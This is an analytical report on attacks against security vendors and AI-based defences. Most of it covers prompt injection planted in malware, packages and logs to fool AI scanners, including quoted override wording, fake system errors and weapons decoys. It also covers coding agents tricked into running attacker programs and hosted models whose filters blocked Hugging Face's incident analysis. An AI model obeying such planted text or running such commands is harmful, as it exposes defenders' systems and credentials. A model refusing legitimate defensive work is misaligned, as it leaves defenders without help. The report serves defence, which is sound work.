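Ransomware groups want to test whether their malware will get past a defence before they use it on a victim. They need a working copy of the product to do this, but vendors try not to sell to criminals. SentinelOne found that sellers on criminal forums do a busy trade in renting out or selling access to EDR software and consoles. Automated accounts on Telegram handle some of this trade.

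Other criminals get in with passwords that malware has stolen from customers, or bribe employees. Some groups have offered people at targeted companies $20,000 or more for inside help. The ransomware group Nitrogen, which SentinelOne believes is run by a well-funded Russian, poses as a real business to buy genuine licences. It sets up imitation domains and email addresses, then buys through small resellers that make few checks.

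Criminals can also pay for "EDR Testing-as-a-Service", in which someone else runs their malware against several products. Uren explains that these services stop the products from sending detected files back to the vendors. This avoids the problem that Yuan and colleagues had with VirusTotal, where uploading a file led to earlier detection.

SentinelOne looks for unusual console logins and revokes access that it thinks has leaked. A copy of the software disconnected from the company's platform is less useful to a criminal, because malware that gets past that copy may still fail against the full product.

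The motive of the ransomware group Black Basta is easier to establish than that of any other group in the two reports. Its leaked internal messages show members testing against SentinelOne, CrowdStrike, Carbon Black and Palo Alto Networks before attacks. They were preparing to extort money from other organisations, and SentinelOne was one of several obstacles.

### The market in tools that shut down EDR

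Many ransomware groups now use a separate tool to shut down a victim's defences just before encrypting the files. ESET's *EDR killers explained beyond the drivers* counts almost 90 such tools in use. By March 2026 they had become a standard part of ransomware attacks, according to Help Net Security's *EDR killers are now standard equipment in ransomware attacks* (2026).

Ransomware is hard to disguise because it encrypts many files quickly. Ransomware groups also release new versions often and would have to disguise each one. A tool that briefly stops the defence lets them keep the ransomware itself simple.

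The market has developed around a division of labour between ransomware operators and their affiliates. Operators supply the encryption software, usually for a monthly fee or 5–20% of the ransom, and affiliates carry out the intrusions. Affiliates normally choose their own tool for shutting down EDR. Most adapt published code, but others buy a finished product for hundreds to thousands of dollars. ESET saw affiliates of the Qilin, Akira and Gentlemen gangs use the same commercial tool, which also appeared in an attack by a fourth gang, RansomHouse.

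ESET strongly suspects that AI helped write some of the tools, including one used by the gang Warlock. In recent attacks, Warlock has sometimes tried dozens of tools on one victim until something worked. ESET concedes that there is no reliable way to tell AI-written code from human-written code, especially after a criminal has disguised it.

The tools are poor evidence of who carried out an attack. Unrelated tools share components, and developers replace the components in a single tool over time, so ESET warns against identifying a gang from a single component. The tools are also poor evidence of hostility to a particular vendor. MS-ISAC's *Prominent Qilin Ransomware Leveraging Tool to Disable Endpoint Security Products* (2026) describes a tool containing more than 300 names of EDR components from the major security companies. Its developer evidently wanted it to work wherever an affiliate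 might need it.

The tools stop the software around the model, so improving the model does not protect against them. A vendor that improves its model may even increase demand for the tools.

### The reconnaissance of October 2024

In October 2024 SentinelOne noticed repeated attempts to connect to several of its servers that must be reachable from the internet. The company examined the servers and found no sign of a break-in. It judged with high confidence that the activity was limited to mapping certain servers and checking whether they were available.

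To find out who was responsible, SentinelOne first examined the rented server making the connections. It sent its traffic through a second server, whose name imitated a large South Asian telecommunications company. A search for the second server's unusual technical fingerprint turned up more servers, one of which had controlled malware inside a South Asian government body that same month.

Domain records strengthened the connection. Two domains were registered through the same registrar at the same second on 24 October 2023. One was used in the government intrusion. The other combined "sentinel" with "XDR", an industry term for software that detects attacks across several kinds of system. SentinelOne thinks the second domain was probably meant to pass for its own. From February to April 2025, it pointed to the address of the server that had controlled the malware in the government intrusion.

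The shared servers and registration times are good evidence that the same people managed the infrastructure for both operations, but they do not prove that the same hackers carried them out. SentinelOne points out that a third party may have run the servers for several groups, a common arrangement in Chinese espionage.

SentinelOne attributes the wider cluster of activity, which it calls PurpleHaze, to China-linked hackers with high confidence, but it is much less sure which ones. It sees loose connections to APT15, a suspected Chinese espionage group, and to UNC5174, which researchers believe is a contractor for China's Ministry of State Security. UNC5174 specialises in breaking into systems and is suspected of passing the access to other groups. The people who probe a server may therefore not know how another group will use that access.

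### The intrusion at a hardware supplier

At the beginning of 2025, SentinelOne found that hackers had broken into a company that managed hardware logistics for its employees. (The April report dated this intrusion to 2024, but the June report is more detailed.) An intruder at such a supplier might be able to tamper with a laptop before an employee receives it. SentinelOne checked its hardware, software and infrastructure and found no evidence that the attack had spread to them.

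The hackers used ShadowPad, a program that several suspected Chinese groups share for secretly controlling infected computers. SentinelOne found that the same operation affected more than 70 organisations between July 2024 and March 2025, including manufacturers, governments, banks and research bodies. It attributes these intrusions to China-linked hackers with high confidence, but has not established whether the same people probed its servers.

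Stamos believed that SentinelOne was the real target, because the supplier had few clients. SentinelOne wrote in its two reports that it was unclear whether the hackers meant to go beyond the supplier. That caution seems right, because the hackers probably entered most of the 70 organisations through a known flaw in Check Point network devices, and may have chosen the supplier simply because it had a vulnerable device. With that many victims, one could easily turn out to supply a security company. Stamos's theory would be much stronger if the hackers had searched the supplier's files for SentinelOne or altered equipment meant for its staff, but the reports mention neither.

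Even the motive for the wider operation is uncertain. In some related attacks, the hackers also installed ransomware, and SentinelOne could not tell whether they wanted money, a distraction, a false trail or a way to destroy evidence.

### Three explanations for the reconnaissance

SentinelOne concluded that the October 2024 probing was "likely in preparation for potential future actions", but did not say which. The hackers might have wanted to spy on customers, study the product or prepare to sabotage it.

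The evidence best supports espionage against SentinelOne's customers as the motive. According to the April report, the Chinese hackers were also probing particular high-value organisations that SentinelOne protects. The infrastructure used for the probing overlapped with that used in an intrusion at a government body, and tools from that intrusion also appeared at a European media company. Both are typical espionage targets. SentinelOne attributed the activity to China using servers, malware and domain records, so it did not need to assume an espionage motive to identify the hackers. The imitation domain also fits this explanation, because traffic to it from a customer's network might look like the security product's normal traffic. However, the company reports no case of anyone using it that way.

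The attackers may also have wanted to study the product as part of the same plan. A spy who wants to stay hidden on a customer's network would benefit from knowing what SentinelOne detects. But the ransomware groups found easier ways to begin than mapping the company's servers, and a state could obtain a licence through a front company, as Nitrogen did. Neither report describes an attempt to reach detection rules, a trained model or its training data. The probing resembles the early intrusion that Hoffman predicted, but there is no sign that machine learning was the reason for it.

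The argument that the hackers intended sabotage is based almost entirely on what access would have allowed them to do. An intruder who controlled SentinelOne's systems might have been able to turn off protection for many customers at once, perhaps during an international crisis. The hackers did not get far enough to show whether they wanted to do this. They made no visible effort to embarrass the company, and the public learned of the attempts only because SentinelOne disclosed them. The hackers may have wanted to keep open the options of both espionage and sabotage, as Lohn suggests attackers sometimes do.

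### Other intrusions at security companies

Attackers have often used security companies to reach other targets. In 2011 Chinese state-sponsored hackers stole secret keys from RSA, whose SecurID devices generated login codes for other companies' employees. Uren notes that investigators linked the theft to break-ins at the defence contractors Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman and L-3 that year. Hackers also altered CCleaner, a computer-cleaning program owned by the antivirus company Avast. People downloaded the altered version more than two million times, but the hackers, who evidently wanted a few particular victims, went on to attack only 40 computers.

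Security companies can be intelligence targets in their own right, because their analysts investigate state hackers and a state may want to know what the analysts have found. Uren lists Kaspersky, which intruders compromised in 2015 and 2023, and Mandiant and CrowdStrike, both targets in the SolarWinds compromise of 2020.

The closest case from 2026 involves Trellix, which was formed in 2021 when McAfee Enterprise and FireEye merged. The company advertises automated, AI-powered threat detection in its *Intelligence-led Cyber Resilience*. It has tens of thousands of customers and claims to protect hundreds of millions of systems, according to Techzine's *Trellix reports data breach following unauthorized access to source code repository*. In May 2026 Trellix announced that an intruder had accessed part of its source code. It had found no evidence that the intruder had exploited the code or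 affected the process for releasing it to customers.

SecurityWeek's *Ransomware Group Takes Credit for Trellix Hack* reports that the extortion group RansomHouse claimed responsibility for the theft of Trellix's source code and published screenshots of the company's internal services. If the claim is true, the group probably wanted Trellix to pay. An extortionist does not need to use the code, because the vendor may pay to avoid embarrassment and alarm among its customers. The group would then be threatening to damage trust in Trellix to make money, and would carry out the threat mainly to warn the next victim. Without the claim, the theft might look like preparation for attacks on customers, since source code could help an attacker evade or disable the product.

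Before RansomHouse's claim, Kovacs had suggested another explanation in *Trellix Source Code Repository Breached*. The breach coincided with a campaign by profit-driven hackers who tampered with software development tools and affected several other security firms, including Checkmarx and Aqua Security. Timing alone is weak evidence, but this explanation also suggests a financial motive. According to The Hacker News' *CrowdSec Says TanStack npm Attack Led to Copy of 170 Private GitHub* (2026), CrowdSec, another security company, disclosed in September 2026 that an intruder had copied about 170 of its private code repositories using an access token linked to a similar attack on development tools.

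An attack that November shows how quickly someone studying a security product can go on to attack its customers. The target was cPGuard, a security suite for web-hosting servers made by OPSShield. Zorz (2026), in *Poisoned cPGuard update hits thousands of web hosting servers*, reports that the attacker registered under a false name, ordered a free trial and studied how the software communicated with OPSShield's licensing system. About ten hours after first probing the company, the attacker uploaded a fake update. About 2,950 customer servers installed the update, which stole password data and access keys and left a backdoor.

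OPSShield could not have told from the trial account alone whether the customer was a competitor, a researcher or a thief. The fake update showed that the aim was theft, because the attacker used the product to steal from the servers it protected. OPSShield thinks the attack was fast because the attacker used AI tools, but it has not identified the attacker or established how they obtained the key needed to upload an update.

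## Malware containing text meant for AI analysts, 2025–2026

The attacker who turned cPGuard against its customers first had to study how it worked. Malware writers have also tried a much easier method, leaving a message for the defender's AI inside the malware. The message does nothing when the program runs and can affect the analysis only if a language model reads the file. Between early 2025 and September 2026, this kind of prompt injection spread from a few crude scripts to malware that analysts link to North Korea and Russia.

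### Skynet and FRUITSHELL

In early June 2025 an anonymous user in the Netherlands uploaded to VirusTotal an unfinished program that its author had named Skynet. According to Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025), the program looks for signs that it is running in a sandbox, tries to read a private key for logging in to other computers, and sets up a connection through Tor. But it prints the stolen data on the screen instead of sending it to anyone, and the researchers took it for a component or a test version.

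Skynet also contains a paragraph addressed to a language model. The author asks the model to forget its earlier instructions, act as a calculator and reply "NO MALWARE DETECTED" if it understands. That reply would only acknowledge the new instructions, but a program that searches the model's answer for a verdict might treat it as one.

Check Point Research tried the text on two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1, but both carried on analysing the code. The researchers thought the wording was far from anything that would work. They could only speculate about the author's motive, suggesting practical interest, technical curiosity, a personal statement or all three. Investigators have little other evidence of motive, because the program has no known victim and sends nothing to an operator. The wording makes the objective clear, but a criminal, a student or a researcher could have written it.

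Check Point's *AI Evasion* calls Skynet the first documented case, but Fetterman (2026), in *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, has since identified an older one, FRUITSHELL. It is one of four malware families in a collection that Cisco's research group, Talos, began with samples from January 2025. FRUITSHELL is a short script that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. In a two-line comment, its author tells any AI that there is no need to analyse the file because it only generates prime numbers. The script contains no code for generating prime numbers. Google's threat analysts have reported that attackers are using FRUITSHELL.

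Over the next 15 months Talos found the same comment, word for word, in nine other scripts by at least four actors. The comment is therefore poor evidence of who wrote a piece of malware, much like the components that criminals share in their tools for shutting down EDR. Fetterman infers that people who add such text believe AI tools will examine their files. That inference is reasonable when someone has composed the text with care, but copying a comment takes no effort, and a person who pastes it in may have no opinion on whether it works.

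### The leaked Shai-Hulud code and the Hades packages

In 2026 attackers began aiming such text at scanners that check software packages. Developers build programs partly from packages of other people's code, which they download from public registries such as npm (for JavaScript) and PyPI (for Python). Security companies increasingly use language models to inspect suspicious packages and summarise what they do.

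Shai-Hulud is a worm, a program that spreads by itself. It steals passwords and access keys from developers' computers, then uses them to publish infected versions of more software packages. On 12 May 2026 the criminal group behind it, TeamPCP, apparently released the source code on GitHub. GitHub soon removed the code, but other users had already copied it, according to Datadog Security Labs' *Shai-Hulud Goes Open Source* (2026).

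The threat-intelligence company Dataminr (2026) found that TeamPCP had put "refusal strings" in its repositories to stop AI tools from analysing the code. SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026), a report on different malware, notes that the leaked Shai-Hulud code carried one of these strings, aimed at Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code.

Anthropic published a fixed string of characters that made Claude refuse every time, so that developers could test how their software handled a refusal partway through an answer. Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, explains that an attacker could stop Claude by putting the string anywhere in the material it read, such as a file or a log. Claude could also refuse every later request, because many applications resend the whole conversation each time, including the string.

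This method was far more reliable than Skynet's paragraph because the attacker did not have to persuade the model. However, the string worked only on Claude, and a developer could defeat it by deleting that known sequence of characters before the model saw the file. Anthropic had disabled the string by the end of May 2026, so it could have protected the leaked code for a few weeks at most.

A related worm, Hades, spread through Python packages for biology and machine learning in June 2026. A wave on 8 June affected at least 29 packages, and SecurityWeek reports a total of 471 malicious files across npm and PyPI. When a developer's program loads an infected package, the package downloads software for running JavaScript and uses it to start a large, heavily disguised file.

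That file begins with a plain-text message for AI scanners. StepSecurity (2026), which sells protection for software development, found that the message instructs the model to ignore the code below, classify the package as verified clean infrastructure and write a safe report. ESET's *GuardBreaker* (2026) recounts that Socket, another company that scans packages, found fake system instructions together with content about weapons, chosen to break AI providers' rules. According to Tom's Hardware's *New malware campaign tricks AI scanners with fake nuclear weapon prompts*, the attackers also told the model that it was running in an unrestricted mode.

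The two kinds of text work well together, whether or not the attackers planned it. One model may obey the instructions and report that the package is clean, while a more cautious one may reject them but refuse to continue because of the weapons request. Neither response gives a useful assessment of the code underneath. Zscaler, a security company, compared Hades with two related waves of attacks and found text for AI scanners only in Hades.

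The attackers' motive is fairly clear from the rest of the operation. Both worms steal credentials, and Dataminr reports that TeamPCP has supplied stolen credentials to a ransomware operation and an extortion group. A worm that spreads by publishing packages can spread further the longer scanners miss it, so even a short delay would justify adding a few lines of text. It is harder to establish who carried out a particular attack, because TeamPCP offered $1,000 in cryptocurrency to whoever used Shai-Hulud for the largest supply-chain attack, and anyone could modify the code once it was public.

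Analysts can also mistake harmless text for an attack. Dataminr reported that TeamPCP's announcement of the contest on Telegram ended with an invisible line asking for an ethical answer without sexual content. It first allowed that somebody might have copied the line from elsewhere or included it by accident, but then judged it a deliberate injection because the same words appeared in at least twelve positions during Dataminr's AI-assisted analysis, including between the AI's calls to its tools. But the author of a Telegram post has no obvious way to place text between those calls. The analysis software or the model's provider could easily do so, and if either did, the line was more likely a safety reminder than an attack.

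### Fake system failures in macOS.Gaslight

macOS.Gaslight appeared on VirusTotal on 22 May 2026, and SentinelLABS, SentinelOne's research team, analysed it the following month. The program gives its operator remote control of a Mac through the messaging service Telegram. It can also copy browser data, the history of typed commands and the file where macOS stores saved passwords. It contains 38 fake system messages, which SentinelLABS believes were meant for AI triage tools.

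The trick depends on the template that triage software usually fills in for the model, which puts markers around the file's untrusted text. The software reports any errors to the model outside these markers.

Gaslight contains imitations of these markers. A code fence, which programmers use to set off a block of code, encloses the text, and a placeholder like those in a prompt template separates the messages. When the triage software copies all this into its own template, the model reads a marker that seems to end the untrusted material, followed by what looks like a series of reports from the software.

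According to these reports, a login token has expired, the computer has run out of memory, the disk is full and repeated operations have failed. Others describe injection vulnerabilities and problems flagged by static analysis. A model that treats the reports as true has good reason to give up, shorten its own report or refuse to continue.

Skynet's author gave the model an order, whereas Gaslight's authors gave it false information about its own situation. False information may be more effective against current defences. A filter that searches for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" would find nothing, and a model trained not to follow commands in a file may still accept a false report that a disk is full. The number of messages also makes the deception more convincing, because a session that was really failing would produce many errors.

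SentinelLABS reports no test of whether the messages worked on any model. A fake message has to resemble the format of the tool that reads it, and formats differ between tools. Some models also have defences against such text. Pillar Security's *Your agents answer to Hades* cites Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, which warns that text resembling a system command can trigger the model's defences against prompt injection. Claude may then show the text to the user instead of acting on it. Developers can add a simpler safeguard by having the software that runs the model check whether the disk is full.

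SentinelLABS attributes Gaslight with high confidence to a cluster of activity aligned with North Korea. It bases this attribution mainly on XProtect, Apple's built-in malware scanner for macOS. The name of Apple's rule for Gaslight places it in a family called BONZAI, which SentinelLABS associates with North Korean hackers. A related BONZAI file also matches a rule from AIRPIPE, another family that SentinelLABS links to North Korea.

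This evidence is less direct than it sounds, because the rule for Gaslight recognises the file only by its hash (a fingerprint of that exact file), not by code it shares with other malware. The match therefore shows that Apple put Gaslight in the BONZAI family, but not why. Apple may have had good technical reasons, and SentinelLABS knows this family well, but outsiders can't check the link from a rule's name alone. Gaslight also poses as an Apple system service, a disguise many malware authors use.

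The attribution was not based on the fake messages, and they are weak evidence of a motive. Saved passwords and browser data are useful to both thieves and spies, and SentinelLABS names no victim whose identity might help distinguish theft from espionage.

### A false verdict, an abandoned analysis and a refusal

In September 2026 ESET described a similar comment in malware from UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group that had attacked a target in Ukraine. The group's script contained a decoy request for help building a nuclear weapon, meant to make a language model refuse to read further before it reached the malicious code. ESET named the technique GuardBreaker.

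This attribution is better supported than Gaslight's, because the script installed MATCHBOIL, a program that only UAC-0099 is known to use. In other recent attacks, the group's malware checked whether the analysis tools IDA and Wireshark were running. The decoy is therefore probably another precaution against inspection, and nothing suggests that the group wanted to discredit AI-based defence.

GuardBreaker's comment is probably harder for AI providers to counter than the string in Shai-Hulud. Anthropic could disable a test string without making Claude less safe, but GuardBreaker relies on models refusing questions about nuclear weapons, and no provider wants its model to answer those. The attacker can also rephrase the request or choose another forbidden subject, and the same comment may work on models from several companies.

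These cases involve three different aims:

| Aim | What the attacker does | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| A false "harmless" verdict | Instructs the model to report the file as clean | FRUITSHELL, Skynet, Hades |
| An abandoned analysis | Makes the session appear to have failed, or gives the model too much to read | Gaslight, an npm package full of repeated text |
| A refusal | Includes material that triggers a safety rule | Shai-Hulud, Hades, GuardBreaker |

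The npm package in the table repeated the phrase "You're absolutely right!" tens of thousands of times. ESET explains that the package's author hoped to fill the model's context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at once, so that the malicious script after the phrase would not fit. ESET expects attackers to try related tricks, such as oddly structured files that a scanner only partly reads, or malicious code labelled confidential.

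A false verdict helps the attacker directly, because the analyst or the software may close the alert. An abandoned analysis or a refusal produces no verdict, so the result depends on what the surrounding software does. If it lets files through when the model fails to answer, a refusal is as useful to the attacker as a false verdict. If it holds the file and sends it to an analyst, the attacker has drawn attention to the malware, because a script containing a request for instructions to build a nuclear weapon is far more suspicious than an ordinary script.

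Holding every unanswered file, however, can let an attacker use refusals to overload analysts, much as false alarms do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a triage service examines 10,000 files a day and that 20 of them normally end without a verdict. An analyst can check 20 files. But if an attacker submits 2,000 junk files that each contain a weapons request to trigger a refusal, the analysts have 2,020 files to check, and the real malware may be anywhere among them.

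### Refusals that block defenders without any trick

Language models can refuse to help a defender even when no attacker has tried to provoke a refusal. This happened to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, after AI agents broke into its systems in July 2026. Its staff wanted to use AI to reconstruct the intruders' actions from a log of more than 17,000 events. They first sent the material to leading models hosted by commercial providers.

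The providers' safety filters blocked the requests. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the analysis required staff to submit large amounts of real attack commands and exploit code, and that the filters could not tell a defender from an attacker. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. With it, they finished the work in hours instead of the usual days. Using it also kept the log, which referred to stolen credentials, on the company's systems.

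The ordinary record of an attack caused these refusals, not text planted by the intruders. An investigator who saw only the refusals might have suspected a trick like GuardBreaker. To show that somebody provoked a refusal on purpose, the investigator would need to find material in the file that has no other function, such as a weapons request in a comment.

Hugging Face recommends that defenders choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it. It says its experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". The same filters also hinder attackers, and a provider that removed them to help incident responders would help criminals too. The malware developer whom Sophos found in May 2026 apparently labelled the project as authorised testing to get around Claude's rules, which suggests the rules were at least an inconvenience.

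*Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Talos read logs of attackers' prompts and found that the attackers got past AI safety filters by splitting a malicious task into smaller ones or claiming to own the target. Both methods are easier for an attacker than for a defender in Hugging Face's position. An attacker can ask for one innocent-looking piece of code at a time, while a defender who wants to understand an intrusion has to show the model the whole attack, including the most alarming parts.

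One remedy is for providers to verify defenders' identities and relax the filters for them. Anthropic was already doing this for Claude before the Hugging Face intrusion. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, described a block by Claude's cybersecurity safeguards around the end of May. Its author thought the block was right and reported that a way around it became available within three hours. The author had the impression that Anthropic looked for public security work connected to a particular organisation, such as published research, discovered vulnerabilities or conference talks.

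Three hours is a long wait during an intrusion, so a security team would need to apply beforehand. A small company's administrator may have no published research to show. Hugging Face has told the providers about its experience, but it was also concerned about sending an attacker's data and its own credentials to an outside company, and vetting alone would not have addressed that.

Vetted access might not help against GuardBreaker either. A provider that lets a defender examine malware has no reason to let them ask about nuclear weapons, so a request about those weapons could still stop the analysis. Such a request may therefore work better for the attacker than text about hacking.

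### Measured success and defences

Fetterman provides the most useful measurement of how often such text works. Talos traced the techniques used in 84 samples from January 2025 to July 2026, and in its tests the best techniques steered the result in the attacker's favour in about 35% of runs. The typical comment in the collection presumably does worse. The figure also does not show that models have become easier to deceive since Check Point Research's test, in which both models resisted a single, badly written prompt.

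A 35% success rate is less alarming in a defence with several layers. The text can also help defenders detect the malware. Malware authors normally encrypt or scramble anything that might identify their files. For example, Datadog Security Labs found that two copies of Shai-Hulud built from the same source code encode their text completely differently, which makes signatures hard to write. But a message for a language model has to remain readable, as Fetterman points out, so a defender can search for it.

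A small calculation shows how much such a search could change the attacker's incentives. Suppose an AI triage tool catches 90% of ordinary malware, an invented figure. If the added text steers 35% of analyses and the tool performs normally on the rest, it misses

0.35 + 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.415

or 41.5% of the files that contain the text, about four times as many as before. Now suppose the defender also searches files for text addressed to AI and finds a share d of them. The combined miss rate is (1 − d) × 41.5%. Once d exceeds about 76%, that falls below the original 10%, and an attacker would do better to leave the text out.

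Reaching 76% may be harder than it sounds. An attacker can express the same message in many ways, and Gaslight's messages do not read like instructions. A crude search would cause false positives, because legitimate software projects now contain rule files that developers write for their AI coding assistants. Readable text can also go unnoticed. In late June 2026, a month after Gaslight was uploaded, none of the static scanners on VirusTotal flagged it.

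It might help to run the analysis three times and investigate if any run finds malware. The attacker would then have to deceive the model all three times. The chance of that is 0.35³, or about 4%, if the runs are independent. They probably aren't, because text that deceives a model once is likely to deceive it again. Repeating the analysis with a different model should be more effective, especially against a trick that works on only one company's product.

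Fetterman and SentinelLABS advise developers to treat everything inside a malware sample as evidence, never as an instruction. Fetterman would keep AI in the analysis and design the software around this rule. SentinelLABS adds that developers should be ready to keep hostile content away from the model altogether. Language models mix instructions with data, so developers have to enforce the rule partly with ordinary code.

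For scripts, that code could remove comments before the model reads the file, since comments do not affect what a program does. This would have hidden the messages in FRUITSHELL and GuardBreaker from the model. It would not work on Skynet or Gaslight, which store the text inside the compiled program, where it is hard to distinguish from text the program needs. The removed comments should still go to an analyst, because they may be the clearest sign that the file is malicious.

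Frichette recommends that developers detect refusals explicitly, clear the conversation before trying again, and pass the job to a fixed rule or a person if the model still refuses. A sudden rise in refusals should also trigger an alert. Dataminr advises reviewing likely malicious repositories manually as well as with AI.

Defenders can also detect malware by what it does when it runs. A comment about prime numbers doesn't affect a sandbox that records a script opening a connection to an attacker's server, or EDR software that detects a program copying saved passwords. If the language model classifies a file as harmless but the sandbox records it stealing credentials, the security software should follow the sandbox result.

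## Attacks on AI agents that review code, 2026

People who put messages to AI analysts in malware wanted a wrong verdict or none, but a model that only gives verdicts can't run the malware. An AI agent that reviews code often can, because it has permission to run commands and testing software usually means running it. An attacker who deceives the agent may be able to run a program on the reviewer's computer, with access to the reviewer's files and passwords. The agent therefore gives the attacker an opening that didn't exist when the reviewer only read the code.

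### The Friendly Fire demonstration

On 8 July 2026 the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, published Friendly Fire, a demonstration of this danger. The institute's *Exploit Brief* describes how two of its researchers, Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf, got two popular coding agents to run an attacker's program during a security review.

Milanov and Khlaaf tested Anthropic's Claude Code with three models (Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8) and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5. Both agents ran on Linux with no plug-ins or special configuration. They used auto mode in Claude Code and auto-review in Codex, where a classifier approves the commands it labels safe and the user sees only the rest. Milanov and Khlaaf added misleading material to a copy of geopy, a Python library for looking up map coordinates, and asked each agent in one sentence to perform security testing.

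The added material presented a malicious program as a routine part of the project's own security checks. The agents concluded that running it was part of the job and didn't ask the user first. Milanov and Khlaaf had written the material for Sonnet 4.6, but it worked unchanged on the other three models. In some runs, Sonnet 5 noticed that the added files did not belong to the genuine library, and Opus 4.8 noticed that the program did not match its supposed source code, but both still ran the program.

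Milanov and Khlaaf write that they repeated the attack "numerous times, with success", but they give no success rate. They stopped once the program had run and did not try to gain further privileges or reach other machines. The Hacker News (2026) reported no known use by real attackers and noted that the tested setup did not isolate the program from the host computer. Vaughan (2026), in *The Friendly Fire Exploit*, argues that Codex's default settings would have blocked the attack. In July, users of both products had to choose the automatic mode themselves. Anthropic began making it the default for most Claude Code plans in August, so many more people now use it.

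### The hackerbot-claw campaign

An attacker has already tried to manipulate an AI code reviewer outside the laboratory. Between 21 February and 2 March 2026, a GitHub account called hackerbot-claw attacked at least seven open-source projects, including ones run by Microsoft and Datadog. The account described itself as an autonomous security research agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 and asked for cryptocurrency donations. Sharma (2026) reconstructed the attacks from public records for the security company StepSecurity in the original incident report, *hackerbot-claw*.

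Most of the attacks exploited automatic checks rather than deceiving an AI. Projects on GitHub often run these checks when an outsider proposes a change, and some ran the outsider's code with the project's own privileges. Sharma first counted four projects where the attacker's code had run, and later at least six. The worst damage was to Trivy, a widely used vulnerability scanner made by Aqua Security. The attacker used an access token stolen from the project to make its repository private, delete years of releases and publish a suspicious extension for a code editor.

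The project ambient-code/platform used Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, to review proposed changes. The attacker replaced the project's instruction file, which Claude Code normally treats as trusted guidance, with instructions to make an unauthorised change and post a false approval. Claude refused and warned the maintainers. The attacker then disguised the instructions as ordinary review policy, and Claude refused again. The second review took 89 seconds and cost $0.39.

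The project's maintainers had let any GitHub user start a review, which left the reviewer unusually exposed. But they had limited it to reading proposed changes and issues and commenting on changes. As Sharma points out, a deceived reviewer therefore could not have altered any files. It could still have posted the false approval as a comment.

Sonnet 4.6 refused these instructions in February but ran the Friendly Fire program in July. The most likely explanation is that hackerbot-claw asked for actions that don't belong in a code review, whereas Friendly Fire made the harmful step look like the review the user had requested. The type of file does not explain the difference, because Milanov and Khlaaf also succeeded with a variant that used the project's instruction file. Claude's refusals are good evidence that it resists crude manipulation, but weak evidence of how well it resists a careful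 attacker.

Datadog receives nearly 10,000 proposed code changes a week, according to Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper in *When an AI agent came knocking*. Datadog Security Labs' *TeamPCP hitting supply chains, AI agents leveling up* reports that the company's AI reviewer flagged hackerbot-claw's malicious change within seconds. Datadog Security Labs credits ordinary restrictions with stopping the attack, including access tokens that permitted very little and workflows that held no important secrets. Sharma infers from a delay of about two and a half minutes in the logs that the attacker's code probably did run at Datadog. Both accounts can be right, because these restrictions would have limited the harm the code could do if it ran.

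A less restricted agent did cause an unauthorised release that February. Cline, which makes a coding assistant, used an AI agent to sort incoming bug reports. Tenki, which sells an AI code reviewer, reports that attackers put misleading text in the title of a bug report, obtained a token for publishing software and used it to release a version of Cline's package. The release was gone within eight hours and only installed a harmless AI agent, but it could have delivered malware to everyone who updated.

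It is unclear what hackerbot-claw's operator wanted. In a message left in Trivy's repository, the attacker claimed to have revoked a dangerously powerful token and told the maintainer, "You're safe now". That fits the account's description of itself as a researcher, but a researcher would have had no need to delete the releases. The public boasting and the request for donations suggest that the operator wanted attention, money or both. The main evidence that an AI worked alone is the account's own description, which its operator could have made up.

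### Misleading text in logs and error reports

Attackers can also reach a defender's AI without proposing any code. Servers record failed logins, requested web addresses and error messages, and an outsider can choose much of the wording. If a security operations centre (SOC) uses a language model to read those records, an attacker can get text to the model before breaking into anything.

In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) measured how misleading text in logs affects GPT-4o mini, a small and now old OpenAI model. They generated artificial logs, added misleading text to the malicious entries, and had the model classify the entries, summarise them or recommend a response. They tested each combination of task, attack and defence on 120 malicious entries.

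Direct orders to ignore earlier instructions never produced a wrong classification. False claims of authority, such as a note that appeared to come from the security team, made the model label 68% of the malicious entries harmless. Telling the model that log fields were untrusted data cut this to 15%. Summaries were easier to corrupt. Text that imitated the structure of trusted output succeeded 96% of the time with no defence, and 38% of the time when the model had to answer in a fixed format. The corrupted summaries usually left the attack out or played it down rather than calling it harmless, so software that checks only for false "harmless" labels would miss nearly all of them.

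Averaged over all tasks and types of text, the success rate fell from 26.6% without defences to 11.8% with the best defence. These averages make the defence look better than it is because they include two types of text that seldom worked. An attacker who used the most effective type for each task would have averaged about 68% without defences and 30% with them.

An agent that can act on the logs is more dangerous. In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) asked eight models to investigate and fix faults in cloud systems, using 32 logs and error reports that contained planted commands. Each model saw every log and report five times. Shah's software intercepted the commands, so none of them ran.

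| Model | Issued the planted command | Issued any dangerous command | Issued the planted command when told not to fix anything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 0% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0.6% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 0.6% |
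| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 0% |

Telling the agent to investigate without fixing anything nearly eliminated the problem for every model except Llama. Recognising an attack gave only limited protection. Sonnet 4.6 detected the planted text in 71.9% of trials and never copied its command, but it still issued other dangerous commands in almost a fifth of them.

Llama also issued dangerous commands in 44% of trials with harmless logs. An investigator who finds that an AI agent ran a destructive command therefore can't assume an attacker planted it.

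Microsoft's commercial filter for this kind of text caught one of the 32 cases and Google's caught none, although both recognised the same text when Shah presented it outside a log. Shah recommends giving a debugging agent as few permissions as possible. An agent that can only read logs cannot change a system, even if it follows instructions contained in them.

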